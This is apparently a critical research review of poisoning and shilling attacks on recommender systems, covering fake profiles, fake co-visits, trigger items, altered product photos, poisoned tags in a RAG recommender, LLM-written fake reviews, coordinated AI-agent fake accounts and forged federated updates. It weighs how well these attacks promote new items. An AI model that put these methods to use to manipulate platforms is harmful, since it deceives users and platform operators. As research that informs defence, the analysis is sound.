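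Suppose the operator wants to limit the total damage from 100 fakes to 1 unit, so each account starts with an allowance of 0.01. If every useful rating reduces the error by as much as it could have increased it, an account's allowance doubles with each rating and passes 1 after seven. A fake that rates filler items at their averages, as Lam and Riedl's better-informed fakes did, would gain little allowance because those ratings barely change the predictions.

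Genuine new raters face the same limits, so the system throws away some of their useful information. Resnick and Sami proved that the loss per rater grows at most with the logarithm of n/c. In the example, preparing for 10,000 fakes instead of 100 raises the number of useful ratings a genuine rater needs from seven to 14. They also proved that any equally robust system must discard information at this rate in the worst case. This is because it takes many ratings to tell an informed person from someone guessing at random, so a system that could withstand unlimited fakes would have to ignore everyone.

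The method limits the net damage an account can do, but not the damage to any one item. An attacker can therefore earn credit with accurate ratings and then use it to promote the target. Each fake profile takes more effort, and predictions for the user are not much worse overall, but the target may still reach the top of the list.

The limiter also works less well for new users. The system can't check anyone's ratings for a person who has rated nothing, so every account has only its starting allowance for that person. Resnick and Sami allow the system to treat a group of users who get identical recommendations as one user. A newcomer could then benefit from the group's past ratings, but a fake profile that had earned influence over the group would also influence the newcomer.

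## Can a new item be promoted by tying it to a more popular one?

If a new item scores too low by itself, an attacker can try to link it to one users already like, so that the recommender shows the two together. Researchers have done this on live sites, but only for items that already existed there. A recent attack that applies the idea to fake profiles promotes unpopular items better than ordinary injection does, but still puts them in very few users' lists.

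### Fake co-visits on live sites

Many sites show a list headed "people who viewed this also viewed". Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, attacked recommenders that build these lists from co-visits, where someone views two items in the same browsing session. The attacker repeatedly views the target item together with chosen "anchor" items until the target appears in the anchors' lists. The attack uses fake visits instead of complete fake profiles, so the attacker needs no accounts on a site that counts anonymous visits.

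For YouTube, Yang and colleagues give the similarity between items i and j as

co-visits to i and j / (visits to i × visits to j)

An anchor's own visits are the same for every candidate on its list, so the ranking depends on the share of each candidate's visits that were co-visits with the anchor. If a new video's only visits are fake co-visits with one anchor, its share is 100%. Suppose the last video on the anchor's list has a share of 10%. The new video would need one fake co-visit to rank above it, while a video with 1,000 unrelated visits would need 112. But if the attacker spread the fake visits evenly over ten anchors, the new video's share with each would fall to 10%.

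YouTube also excluded videos with fewer than a minimum number of views. Fake visits count towards this minimum, so an attacker can still promote a new video but needs more fake visits to do it. Yang and colleagues simulated a catalogue of 100,000 items with a minimum of 500 visits, and promoted ten strictly new items. Even with 10,000 fake co-visits, the chance that a random page visit would display the new item stayed below 0.3%.

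They then promoted 20 existing items on each of YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn for three weeks. On YouTube, each target video entered the recommendation lists of more than 200 anchor videos on average. Those anchors had more than 600,000 views in total before the attack, though this doesn't measure how many people saw the target. The effects were smaller elsewhere. A target restaurant on Yelp entered the lists of just over 20 others, and a target profile on LinkedIn entered about 15.

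Tying a new item to a more popular anchor took more fake co-visits, because the items already in that anchor's list tended to be popular too and shared more visits with it. Item-to-item filtering has a similar trade-off between link strength and reach. In the simulation, an attacker who started with the most popular anchor and worked down reached fewer people than one who weighed each anchor's audience against the number of fake co-visits it required. On YouTube, Yang and colleagues chose anchors with only 500 to 10,000 views.

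The live results show that linking a new item to a popular one can promote it on real sites, but the sites have changed since 2017. Yang and colleagues left open whether the attack would work on the deep-learning recommender that Google had recently described for YouTube.

Fraudsters also tie products to more popular ones. *Group-based Fraud Detection Network on e-Commerce Platforms* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a common fraud on the Chinese shopping site Taobao called "Ride Item's Coattails". Groups of paid workers click on both popular products and a low-quality product, so that the site recommends the low-quality product to other customers. *Large-scale fake click detection for e-commerce recommendation systems* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) presents the first methods aimed specifically at detecting this fraud. The fraud is common, which suggests that it is profitable, but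 the low-quality products it promotes are not necessarily new.

### The trigger item

*IndirectAD*, first released in November 2025 and since revised, applies this approach to injected profiles. It borrows the term "trigger" from attacks on image classifiers, in which a hidden pattern makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer. Here the trigger is an item that the intended audience can easily be persuaded to like. In the paper's example, an attacker who wants to promote a political hat to people with no interest in politics uses a headband as the trigger.

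The attacker trains a surrogate model and tests each item briefly to see which is easiest to promote to the intended audience. That item becomes the trigger, and every fake profile clicks both the trigger and the target. The attacker then adjusts the fakes' other clicks to minimise

α × (loss for the target) + (1 − α) × (loss for the trigger)

Each loss falls as the surrogate ranks its item higher for the audience. The researchers set α to 0.5, which weights the two items equally.

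A trigger item's potential to rise mattered more than its existing appeal to the intended audience. When the trigger was the item that audience ranked highest relative to everyone else, the attack still beat ordinary injection, but its hit ratios were between a quarter and two-thirds of those with the easiest item to promote.

In matrix factorisation, the trigger works like any other filler item, except that all the fake profiles share it. Its score does not pass directly to the target. Sharing the trigger can make a few fakes pull the target's vector in one direction instead of several, but it adds no clicks to the target, so that vector should stay short. If so, the method should help most when the audience has similar tastes, but it should not remove the disadvantage of having few clicks.

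### Results with very few fake profiles

The researchers used four datasets: Amazon books, Amazon art supplies, Steam games and MovieLens-1M. They attacked matrix factorisation, an item autoencoder and Mult-VAE, which is a user autoencoder. For comparison, they ran Tang and colleagues' attack, which promotes the target item directly. They set the number of fake profiles at 0.1% or 0.05% of real users instead of the usual 1%. At 0.1%, this came to only 3 to 15 profiles, depending on the dataset.

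The main experiments promoted items from the upper torso, just below the most popular 5%, to a cluster of users with similar histories. With 0.1% fake profiles, the target books appeared in the top 20 recommendations for 1.14% of the cluster on matrix factorisation and 0.76% on each of the other two victim models, up from zero without an attack. The hit ratio after the attack was 0.83% to 0.94% for Steam games and 0.11% to 0.78% for art supplies. Tang's attack never exceeded a hit ratio of 0.12% on these three datasets.

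The MovieLens result is less convincing. With 0.05% fake profiles, the average hit ratio across the three victim models rose from 6.1% to 6.5%. But the researchers report a separate "clean" result, with no fake profiles, for each attack budget, and those averaged 5.8% and 6.1%. The attack's apparent gain of 0.4 points is about the same size as the 0.3-point difference between these two sets of unattacked models.

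The researchers compared targets by popularity using only the book data, and aimed the attack at a random third of users. The table shows HR@20 with 0.1% fake profiles, averaged over the three victims.

| Target books | No attack | Tang's attack | IndirectAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head (top 5%) | 0.49% | 0.52% | 0.78% |
| Upper torso (next 20%) | 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.39% |
| Lower torso (next 25%) | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0.09% |
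| Tail (bottom half) | under 0.01% | 0.01% | 0.11% |

With the trigger, tail books reached 0.1483% of the audience on matrix factorisation, 0.1132% on the item autoencoder and 0.0741% on Mult-VAE. With Tang's attack, which promotes the books directly, they reached 0%, 0% and 0.0273%. The trigger clearly helped tail books more than direct promotion did, and random variation is unlikely to explain the difference because hit ratios in this group are so low without an attack.

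Head books still gained nearly three times as many percentage points as tail books. But as on Gowalla, the gains did not shrink steadily as popularity fell. Upper-torso books gained the most, and tail books gained slightly more than lower-torso books.

With 0.05% fake profiles, tail books reached 0.0039% of the audience on both matrix factorisation and the item autoencoder. All the percentages in this comparison are multiples of roughly that amount, so it probably represents one book recommended to one user. If so, the larger number of fakes produced 38, 29 and 19 recommendations on the three attacked models, out of about 25,600 possible pairs of a user and a target book.

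### Why similar users were easier to reach

With matrix factorisation as the victim model, the hit ratio for upper-torso books was 1.1429% in the cluster of similar users and 0.4019% in the random group. The cluster also had the higher hit ratio on the other two victim models. The researchers suggest that no single trigger appeals to a varied audience. This fits the earlier example of thriller and cookery readers, in which fake profiles had more effect on one group when they all imitated it.

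Aiming at people with shared tastes is a much older idea. In 2005, Mobasher and colleagues proposed a "segment" attack, in which fake profiles give high ratings to the item being promoted and to items that one group of users likes. They designed it for item-to-item filtering, which had resisted simpler attacks.

A higher hit ratio in the cluster doesn't mean that more people saw the book. The researchers divided users into ten clusters, so the average cluster contains a tenth of all users, while the random group contains a third. The published percentages suggest that the cluster had about 1,050 members, so 1.1429% would be 12 people. If the cluster was of average size, the attack on the random group reached at least as many people. Clustering therefore helps an attacker who wants to reach a particular audience, but not necessarily one who wants as many viewers as possible.

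### How large is the improvement?

After the attack, tail books were shown to about 0.1% of users. A recommender that chose 20 items at random would show any given book to about the same share, assuming the catalogue of 20,679 items reported in the paper's test of average rank. The fake profiles therefore roughly cancelled the books' initial disadvantage, as they did for Tang's tail venues.

The number of viewers per fake account was also low. The fakes equalled 0.1% of all users, and the random audience was a third of all users. With matrix factorisation, a hit ratio of 0.1483% in that audience is about one extra viewer for every two fake accounts. Some people outside the intended audience may also have seen the books, but even if they did so at the same rate, the total would be only about three viewers for every two fake accounts.

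The researchers argue that a hit ratio of around 1% looks modest partly because the top 20 is a strict test. When they also measured the top 50, for upper-torso books and the random audience, the hit ratio roughly doubled, to between 0.68% and 0.81%. A random recommender would also show a book more often in a longer list, so the increase doesn't suggest that the attack had left the books just below the top 20 for many users.

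The target item's average rank stayed near 20,338th out of 20,679. The attack could therefore lift an item into a few users' top 20, which may be enough for an attacker, while leaving it near the bottom for most users.

*IndirectAD* also suggests that the target would do better among people who have just bought or clicked the trigger. Hit ratios for a whole audience would understate this effect, as Zhang and colleagues found when they attacked recommenders that generate the next item in a sequence. But the *IndirectAD* experiments don't measure the effect, which would depend on enough people choosing the trigger.

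None of these experiments used strictly new items. The researchers removed items with fewer than five interactions from the book, art supplies and Steam games data, so even the tail books had some real readers. The comparison by popularity also covers only one dataset.

### A discrepancy in the baseline

The size of IndirectAD's advantage over Tang's attack differs between two tables. In the main results for random audiences, with 0.1% fake profiles on matrix factorisation, Tang's attack has a hit ratio of zero and IndirectAD has 0.4019%. In a later table on detection, under apparently similar settings, the figures are 0.3059% and 0.7375%. On the later figures, direct promotion has some effect, and the trigger raises the hit ratio to about 2.4 times that level.

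The detection table doesn't show how popular the targets were or how often they appeared before the attack. More popular targets could explain why both figures are higher, but the paper doesn't include enough information to check. Because the difference is unexplained, the zero in the main results is weak evidence that direct promotion cannot work at this budget.

### Can a platform spot the link?

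The researchers tested an existing detector that starts from suspicious actions and spreads suspicion to connected users and items. They measured it by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen fake profile looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen real user. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance. The detector's highest score was 0.22, which the researchers interpret as evidence that the attack is hard to detect.

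But a score that far below 0.5 means the detector clearly distinguished fakes from real users, since it consistently rated fakes as less suspicious. If an operator reversed its ratings, the AUC would be at least 0.78, though the operator would need a reason to reverse them, such as examples of earlier attacks.

A simpler detector that looks for unusual pairs of items scored 0.72 against the full version of the attack, meaning that an average fake looks more suspicious than 72% of real users. This is better than chance but not enough to remove fake accounts automatically, because with one fake per 1,000 real users, about 280 real users would look more suspicious than the fake.

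Checking items may detect this attack better than checking accounts. If a new book has no real readers and every fake profile clicks the same trigger, every profile that has clicked the book has also clicked the trigger. The researchers suggest monitoring sudden changes in how often pairs of items appear together, especially for unpopular targets. Yang and colleagues made a similar suggestion for co-visits. An attacker could hide the link by spreading the fake clicks across several triggers, but fewer clicks would then support each link.

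### What would count as clear success?

A convincing test would promote the same items when they have zero, one, five and 20 real interactions, with the same recommender, audience and number of fake profiles each time. It would compare fakes that share a trigger with otherwise identical fakes that don't, because well-chosen filler items could produce some of the gain. Repeating the test on several datasets and reporting the variation between runs would show whether gains of a few recommendations are reliable.

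The new item would also have to reach a useful number of people. If fake profiles numbering 0.1% of users raised its hit ratio from zero to 1% among all users, each fake would bring the item ten viewers. A 1% hit ratio would be well above chance in a catalogue of 20,000 items, and far better than the result for tail books. A smaller gain could still be worthwhile for an expensive product or a carefully chosen audience, but to judge that, the attacker would need to know how many viewers became buyers.

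*CoSimRec* (2026) offers a useful measure for such a test because it separates a target's rise in rank from its visibility to real recipients. In an experiment on MovieLens-1M, fake profiles connected to the rest of the catalogue raised the visibility measure by 0.034 to 0.036 for targets in all three popularity groups. Fake profiles without filler items had almost no effect. An attack would need nearly equal gains like these to overcome the disadvantage of unpopular items, but this one used a 25% injection rate, 250 times the larger rate in *IndirectAD*.

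## Do more realistic or better-informed profiles help?

*IndirectAD*'s trigger changes one filler item in each fake profile. Other researchers have tried to improve the whole profile by copying real people, adding knowledge about items or users, generating behaviour and reviews, or coordinating the fake accounts. Several report large gains. But the two attacks with clearly cold targets were tested very leniently, and the other four papers do not report how many interactions their targets had.

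### What a better profile can change

In matrix factorisation trained on clicks, better filler items have the same limit as *IndirectAD*'s trigger, because they add no clicks to the target. The fakes in the first worked example already imitated real users perfectly, and an item with 5 real clicks still needed 249 of them. Exaggerated fakes, each with a vector 1.5 times as long as a real user's, would reduce this to 222, the fewest possible at any length. This limit is consistent with SharpAP's very small gains on unpopular films.

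More realistic or better-informed profiles can help most when ordinary fake profiles imitate the audience badly, or when the recommender uses data other than clicks, such as item attributes or review text.

### Real profiles from another site

A film with few ratings on one site may have many on another, and the profiles of people who rated it there show which other films its audience likes. CopyAttack, introduced in *Attacking Black-box Recommendations via Copying Cross-domain User Profiles* (Fan, Derr and colleagues, 2020), copies only profiles that include the target film from Flixster or Netflix into MovieLens data. It learns by trial and error which of these profiles to copy and how far to trim them, checking after every three additions whether the film appears in the recommendations for 50 accounts that the attacker controls.

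This could help a film that is new to one site, but not one that is new everywhere. Fan and colleagues left the question of items with no history on the other site to future work.

The 50 target films each had fewer than 10 interactions. With at most 30 copied profiles, the hit ratio for the top 20 places (HR@20) rose from 3.8% to 26.0% on one MovieLens dataset and from 4.6% to 27.0% on another. However, each target was ranked against only 100 randomly chosen films, so random ordering would put it in the top 20 about 20% of the time. A film ranked 1,000th in the full catalogue of 6,984 would reach the top 20 in this test more than nine times in ten, although hardly anyone would scroll far enough to see it in the full ranking. When only the top five places counted, the hit ratio on the first dataset was 4.2%, slightly below the 5% expected by chance.

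The recommender, PinSage, builds an item's vector by combining information from the users connected to it. Fan and colleagues kept its parameters fixed during the attack, so the copied profiles affected the target only through these connections. A target with fewer than ten real users could soon have more fake connections than real ones. The experiment doesn't show whether the gain would remain after retraining.

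The copied profiles were also very long, averaging 695 films on the first dataset, compared with 23 for a real user. This is probably because people who rate obscure films tend to rate many other films. Thirty such profiles would equal only 0.16% of the number of real users but add nearly 5% to the number of interactions.

Fan and colleagues also attacked 50 targets from each of ten popularity groups, and found that the most popular 30% of items were the vulnerable ones. This supports the view that fake profiles struggle to promote new items.

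### Knowledge about items and users

*Knowledge-enhanced Black-box Attacks for Recommendations* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2022) describes KGAttack, which chooses filler items using a knowledge graph, a database that links items to facts such as a film's director, cast and genre. KGAttack starts with the target item, follows the links to related items, and uses feedback from the recommender to learn which ones to include. A new film has these links before it has any ratings, so the fillers could help connect a cold item with the right audience when its ratings give the attacker little guidance.

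Chen, Fan and colleagues used 75 fake profiles to promote ten target items with fewer than 10 interactions each. They attacked PinSage without retraining it and ranked each target among only 100 candidates. On MovieLens-1M, HR@20 rose from zero to 67%.

Most of that gain did not come from the knowledge graph. Profiles containing the target and random fillers reached 46%, and an existing attack that learned from feedback without a knowledge graph reached 61%. On the book and music datasets, KGAttack beat that attack by one percentage point or less.

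The film ranked in the top ten of 100 for only 18% of users, compared with 10% under random ordering. In most of the successes, the film therefore ranked between 11th and 20th, equivalent to roughly 350th to 700th in the full catalogue of 3,532 films.

Knowledge graphs helped attackers more against KGCN, which the researchers did retrain. KGCN uses a knowledge graph itself, so a link between two items can affect its recommendations directly. But a new item may not be in the attacker's graph. The graph for books covered 14,114 of 306,776 titles.

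*Shilling Recommender Systems by Generating Side-feature-aware Fake User Profiles* (Wang and Du, 2025) adds information about users instead of items. Some recommenders use age, gender and occupation to measure how similar users are. The attack copies these attributes from real users and generates ratings to match. A fake profile could then influence real users with whom it shares few ratings, which might help a little-known target reach them, although the attributes provide no information about the target itself.

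Wang and Du chose five films at random from MovieLens-100K, none of which appeared in any user's top five before the attack. With 50 fake profiles and 943 real users, the most successful target reached 61% of users. The paper does not give the number of ratings for any target or compare popular targets with unpopular ones, so it does not test the cold-start limitation.

Wang and Du report that the attack still worked in a further test on a sample of MovieLens-1M, after they added less popular films to the catalogue. This does not show that the targets were among those films.

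The attack's success also depended heavily on the recommender. The recommender that showed the film to 61% of users calculates each film's representation from all of its ratings, so fake ratings change that representation directly. The best reported hit ratios on MovieLens-100K were 13% and 0.5% for two versions of neural matrix factorisation that used personal attributes as well as ratings. The profiles had no useful effect on recommenders that used only ratings.

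### Generated behaviour and reviews

An attacker can also train a model to generate fake users rather than copy real ones. *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion* (Qiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic data. The attack, DLDA, generates a vector for each fake user, guided by the vectors of the target item and of a real user who has interacted with it, then converts the generated vector into clicks on the items that best match it. This could help a target with a small but distinct audience, because the fakes would resemble the few people who already like it, but a strictly new item has no such users to imitate.

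Qiao and colleagues promoted five "unpopular" items at a time, but didn't say how few interactions those items had. They added fake profiles equal to 1% of the number of real users. On MovieLens-1M, HR@50 rose from 0.02% to 0.30% with LightGCN, or about 17 more users for 60 fake profiles. The largest increase on that dataset was from 0.04% to 0.83%, with the recommender NGCF. As in Tang's and Xie's tests, any one of the five films counts as a hit, so a random list of 50 films would score about 7%.

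The results were better on Douban, where the catalogue has 39,586 items and a random list would score about 0.6%. DLDA exceeded that on four of five recommenders and reached 2.1% on one.

These figures need some caution because NDCG is higher than the hit ratio in nine of DLDA's ten results on MovieLens-1M and Douban. This is impossible under the usual definitions, since a hit never adds more to NDCG than to the hit ratio.

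DLDA's HR@50 for popular targets after the attack was 16.7% on MovieLens-100K and 10.1% on MovieLens-1M. The highest figures for unpopular targets were 3.9% and 0.8%. Qiao and colleagues do not report the popular targets' hit ratios before the attack, so the gains cannot be compared.

Fake reviews give attackers another way to influence recommenders that read text. A new product has no reviews, so the fake ones could be all it has. In *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems*, the attack creates fake ratings by adapting those of real users who like similar products. It then has a language model write a review to match each fake rating, using real reviews of similar-looking items as examples. Neither step requires the target product to have any history.

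The attack added fake profiles equal to 3% of real users. Against DeepCoNN, which learns from reviews, it raised the share of users with the target item in their top ten (HR@10) from zero to 56% on Amazon musical instruments data and to 26% on Yelp. It also reached 63% of users on the musical instruments data when the recommender was weighted matrix factorisation. That recommender ignores text, so the fake ratings must have produced the result.

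The musical instruments dataset is also unusually easy to attack. Its 900 products average 11 reviews each, so competing products had little real support, as in the sparse Amazon data that Fang's and Chen's groups used. The 43 fake profiles outnumbered the average product's real reviews by almost four to one, and even simple random profiles put the target in 26% of lists.

The paper gives no rule for choosing targets, no interaction counts and no comparison with popular products. Generated reviews may be a promising way to promote new items on text-based systems, but this experiment does not test the cold-start limitation.

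### Coordinated agents

Most attackers plan all their profiles before adding any. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes AGAS, a system of AI agents that change their behaviour during the attack. A coordinator assigns each fake account a role: testing how the platform responds, interacting with ordinary items as cover, promoting the target, or doing nothing. Over up to 18 rounds, the coordinator tracks the target's rank in recommendations shown to some of the fake accounts and changes the roles if progress stalls.

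This feedback could help with a cold target because the attacker doesn't have to guess which fillers will work. Against network-based recommenders, AGAS also looks for "bridge items" that the target's real users have rated, and uses them to connect the target to more people. It can't find bridge items this way for a strictly new item, which has no real users.

In a test with matrix factorisation on MovieLens-100K, AGAS raised HR@10 for unpopular targets from 0.18% to 4.0%. The best competing attack reached 1.4%, and a random list would show a given film to about 0.6% of users. Unlike the tests of CopyAttack and KGAttack, this one ranked the target against the whole catalogue, so it gives the strongest evidence among these six attacks that better profiles can get unpopular items shown to more people.

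The study by Nguyen and colleagues is weaker evidence about new items, because they do not say how few interactions an "unpopular" item has. They report results for popular targets only in a chart comparing AGAS with other attacks, and they do not state how many fake profiles they used for the main results. In a separate test, the hit ratio rose as they increased the fake profiles from 0.5% to 3% of users.

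The quality of the language model mattered too. The hit ratio was 4.15% with Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.24% with Gemma 2 2B, a much smaller model.

### How the six tests compare

Each row below gives one result from one dataset. The hit ratios are not directly comparable because the list lengths, recommenders and numbers of competing items differ.

| Attack | How targets were chosen | Real interactions per target | Fakes, as % of real users | Hit ratio before and after | Comparison with popular targets |
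|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CopyAttack | 50 at random from rarely rated films | Fewer than 10 | 0.16% | 3.8% to 26.0%, top 20 against 100 others | Yes: the most popular 30% were vulnerable |
| KGAttack | 10 at random from rarely rated films | Fewer than 10 | 1.3% | 0% to 67.2%, top 20 of 100 | No |
| User attributes (Wang and Du) | 5 at random | Not given | 5.3% | 0% to 60.6%, top 5, best target only | No |
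| DLDA | 5 "unpopular" films | Not given | 1% | 0.02% to 0.30%, top 50 | After the attack only |
| Generated reviews | Not given | Not given | 3% | 0% to 56.2%, top 10 | No |
| AGAS | "Unpopular" films | Not given | Not given | 0.18% to 4.0%, top 10 | No direct comparison |

None of the six papers reports results for strictly new items. Only Fan and colleagues both report how many interactions their cold targets had and compare targets by popularity. They found that popular items were more vulnerable.

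### Why looking real is not enough

A realistic profile is less likely to be removed, but it still gives the target only one interaction. Suppose a platform's filter catches 80% of crude fakes and no realistic ones. Sixty crude fakes would then add 12 clicks to the target, and 60 realistic fakes would add 60. Even with those 60 clicks, the item with 5 real clicks in the first worked example would be nearly 190 fake clicks short of the recommendation list.

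Fan and colleagues demonstrate this most clearly. When they copied real profiles at random, without requiring them to include the target, HR@20 on the first dataset barely changed, from 3.8% to 3.9%. These profiles were as realistic as possible, but hardly any of them linked the target to anyone. Complete profiles that did include the target raised HR@20 to 11.7%. Trimming those profiles to 70% of their length raised it to 17.7%, even though this made them less faithful to the real people.

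Optimising for realism can also reduce reach. The review-writing attack normally gives equal weight to promoting the target and avoiding detection. Optimising it only to avoid detection lowered the hit ratio in all ten tests, by between 26% and 67%. Qiao and colleagues include a term in DLDA's training that spreads the fakes out to keep them from forming a suspicious cluster. On Douban, removing this term produced the highest hit ratio of any version in that test, 0.36%, because the fakes became more alike and pulled the target in a more consistent direction. Removing it made almost no difference on the two MovieLens datasets.

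Some of the fakes that these papers describe as realistic are more typical than real users. Qiao and colleagues measured how far users lay from the centre of the real population on MovieLens-100K. The average distance was 1.63 for real users, 1.13 for DLDA's fakes and 1.03 for fakes from Lin's attack. Although Lin's fakes were the most typical, they put unpopular films in only 1.6% of recommendation lists when the recommender was LightGCN, slightly fewer than the 1.7% for random profiles. DLDA reached 2.2%, which is about five more of the 942 users than random profiles reached.

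A detector that looks only for unusual accounts would miss such fakes, but a platform could also look for groups of accounts that are suspiciously typical. AGAS may have a similar weakness. If the published precision and recall refer to fake accounts, one detector on MovieLens-100K flagged about 35% of the fakes and 58% of the real users. That detector would be useless as it stands, but its scores could still help tell the two groups apart.

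### Larger budgets and better access

Some of the highest hit ratios came from attacks with more fakes than the usual 1%. In the generated-review experiments, the hit ratio on Yelp with DeepCoNN rose from 8% when fakes equalled 0.5% of real users to 12% at 1% and 26% at 3%. Attacks did not always need many fakes, however, since about seven were enough to reach 33% of users on musical instruments.

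Access to the complete data mattered less in that paper. When the attacker could see only half the interactions, hit ratios fell by 4% to 14%. DLDA needed only a quarter of the interactions, though its reach was much smaller.

Other attacks need different kinds of access. CopyAttack needs a large collection of profiles from another site, and both CopyAttack and KGAttack need the recommender to respond to new profiles quickly enough to guide the next ones. In their experiments, the attacker got feedback immediately after each batch of three profiles. A platform that retrains its model once a day would give the attacker far fewer chances to adjust, and one that delays the influence of new accounts would give fewer still. Wang and Du's attacker doesn't need this feedback, but it needs a surrogate model that uses personal attributes in much the same way as the victim.

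## Does changing an item's description, or the model's updates, avoid the limit?

Even a convincing fake profile adds only one click or rating to the target item. If this limit is why new items are hard to promote, attacks that don't rely on fake profiles should do better, but they should struggle too if the difficulty is that the items are new. Some researchers have tested this indirectly by altering product photos and text or by tampering with the training process.

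### Altered product photos

Platforms often rank new items by their photos or descriptions, because the items have no clicks yet. The seller usually supplies the photos and descriptions, so a dishonest seller can influence the ranking without any fake accounts. In *Adversarial Item Promotion*, Liu and Larson (2021) promoted 1,000 strictly new items on each of two datasets, one of men's clothing on Amazon and one from Tradesy, a second-hand clothing site where many items are one of a kind.

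For each user, BPR first picked 1,000 candidate items. The researchers added the new item, and a second recommender ranked the whole set using photos. They tested three of these image-based recommenders. AlexRank compares an item's photo with photos of items the user has already chosen. VBPR adds image features to matrix factorisation. DVBPR trains its own image network and calculates

score = user's vector · vector computed from the photo

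Other people's clicks help train the network, but a new item's lack of clicks doesn't lower its score. Changing the item's photo changes its vector immediately.

The least informed attacker knew only which product was popular, and pasted a picture of it into the new item's photo. A better-informed attacker also had the image network, and changed the new item's photo until the network produced similar output for both products' photos. An insider had access to the users' vectors and could raise the new item's score for all users at once. The table shows the share of users who had the new item in their top five, first for Amazon and then for Tradesy.

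| Recommender | Original photo | Popular item pasted in | Image network known | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexRank | 0.11% / 0.03% | 0.17% / 0.00% | 0.36% / 0.02% | 83.0% / 94.0% |
| VBPR | 0.17% / 0.22% | 0.27% / 0.48% | 1.50% / 0.48% | 26.8% / 7.8% |
| DVBPR | 0.10% / 0.11% | 1.81% / 0.05% | 6.46% / 3.84% | 72.1% / 27.1% |

Ranking the candidates at random would put the item in the top five for 0.5% of users. This test is harder than those of CopyAttack and KGAttack because BPR had selected the candidates to suit each user, while CopyAttack and KGAttack used randomly chosen competitors.

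Liu and Larson consider the insider unrealistic and include it to show the greatest possible damage. The attacker with the image network did best against DVBPR, but DVBPR trains that network on the platform's own data, so an outsider probably wouldn't have it. AlexRank and VBPR use pre-trained networks, which are often public, and against them the same attacker reached 0.02% to 1.5% of users.

Pasting in a picture of a popular product takes no technical knowledge. Against DVBPR on Amazon, it increased the average new item's audience from about 34 users to about 620. In the other five tests, the audience stayed below the level expected by chance. The choice of popular product also mattered. On Tradesy, the product was a grey coat that seldom reached users' top five itself, so there was little to gain by resembling it.

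The better results against DVBPR also required fairly strong changes to the photo. In a test of 100 Amazon items, the attacker with the image network reached 5.5% of users with the strongest changes and 0.2% with the weakest. All these figures assume the platform adds the new item to every user's candidates. If the platform tried the item on only 1,000 users, a hit ratio of 6.5% would mean 65 viewers.

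Liu and Larson suggest that platforms could stop sellers from changing photos once an item has attracted interactions. Only new items would then be open to this attack, and those are the items that fake profiles struggle to promote.

### Tags and descriptions

Changing an item's text seems to be less effective for unpopular items. In *Poison-RAG*, Nazary, Deldjoo and di Noia (2025) studied a film recommender that uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). It represents the text about each film numerically and summarises each user by averaging the representations of the films they have rated. It then retrieves the films whose text matches this average best, and a language model reorders them. The attacker tries to promote unpopular films and demote popular ones, and can change films' tags but not their titles, genres or ratings.

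Using data on 365 users and 3,079 films, Nazary and colleagues found that popular films were easier to manipulate than long-tail films. The attack involves no fake profiles, so the difference can't be explained by a single fake click having little effect. One possible reason is that popular films appear in more users' histories, so text about them would tend to be closer to the average user's summary.

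However, the experiment gives little evidence about any single target. One of its main measures, popularity lift, is how much the recommendations as a whole favour popular films. Choosing tags separately for each film lowered it by only 2% in one test, from 0.938 to 0.919. Drawing tags from one pool for the whole catalogue raised it to as much as 1.62 in the same test, which helped the popular films the attacker wanted to demote. A small fall in popularity lift could also come from popular films losing places, without any particular unpopular film gaining many viewers.

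Nazary and colleagues use "cold start" to mean films without tags, about 70% of the catalogue, rather than films without ratings. They propose using a language model to write the missing descriptions, partly as a defence. But with the generated descriptions, an attack with separately chosen tags cut popularity lift by 32%, from 1.360 to 0.930, so by this measure the extra text gave the attacker more influence.

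*Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks Against Embedding-Based Retrieval-Augmented Recommender Systems* (2025) reports, by contrast, that small changes in wording, such as more emotional language or phrases borrowed from similar items, can make unpopular items more visible and are often hard to detect. The results may differ because rewording a description gives an attacker more scope than changing a few tags.

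### False updates from users' devices

Some recommenders use federated learning, which keeps each person's clicks on their own device. A server sends the current item vectors to some of the devices. Each device calculates how the vectors should change to fit its owner's clicks and sends these changes, called updates, back to the server, which combines them. Someone who controls a device can invent an update instead of calculating one from clicks.

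An invented update can be much stronger than a fake click. In BPR, a click pulls the item's vector towards the user's, but the pull weakens as the model learns the preference. Once the model gives a 95% probability that a fake user prefers the target to another item, the pull is 5% of its maximum. An invented update can stay as large as the server accepts in every round, and it can pull the item towards real users' vectors instead of the fake user's.

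Zhang, Huang and colleagues (*PipAttack*, 2021) tested this on the least popular item in each of two datasets, which they considered the hardest possible target. Some films in MovieLens-1M have only one rating. PipAttack moves the target's vector towards those of popular items, which it can do because an item's vector reveals its popularity fairly accurately. The target eventually reached every real user's top five recommendations when malicious accounts made up 10% of users on MovieLens-1M, or 5% on Amazon phone-product data.

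Accounts that could send only fake clicks generally did worse with the same targets. When Zhang and colleagues removed the part of their attack that imitates popular items, the attack took longer but still reached every user with 20% malicious accounts. Direct control over the updates therefore seems to matter more than imitating popular items. But they tested only one target per dataset, and even 10% malicious accounts is ten times the usual budget for fake profiles.

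The attack may also be easy to notice. *FedRecAttack* (Rong, Ye and colleagues, 2022) found that PipAttack reduced recommendation accuracy on MovieLens-1M by about a quarter, although the original PipAttack paper had reported competitive accuracy.

FedRecAttack estimates real users' vectors from a small number of public interactions, such as likes and comments, and aims its updates at those users. Rong and colleagues don't report how many interactions the target items had, but none of these items appeared in any user's top ten before the attack. The table compares FedRecAttack with the best of three simple fake-click attacks on the same federated recommender. Malicious accounts made up 5% of users, and the last two columns show the share of users reached.

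| Dataset | Malicious accounts (approx.) | Average real interactions per item | Fake clicks | FedRecAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | 47 | 59 | 0.2% | 94.8% |
| MovieLens-1M | 302 | 270 | 5.0% | 97.0% |
| Steam | 188 | 22 | 76.4% | 98.5% |

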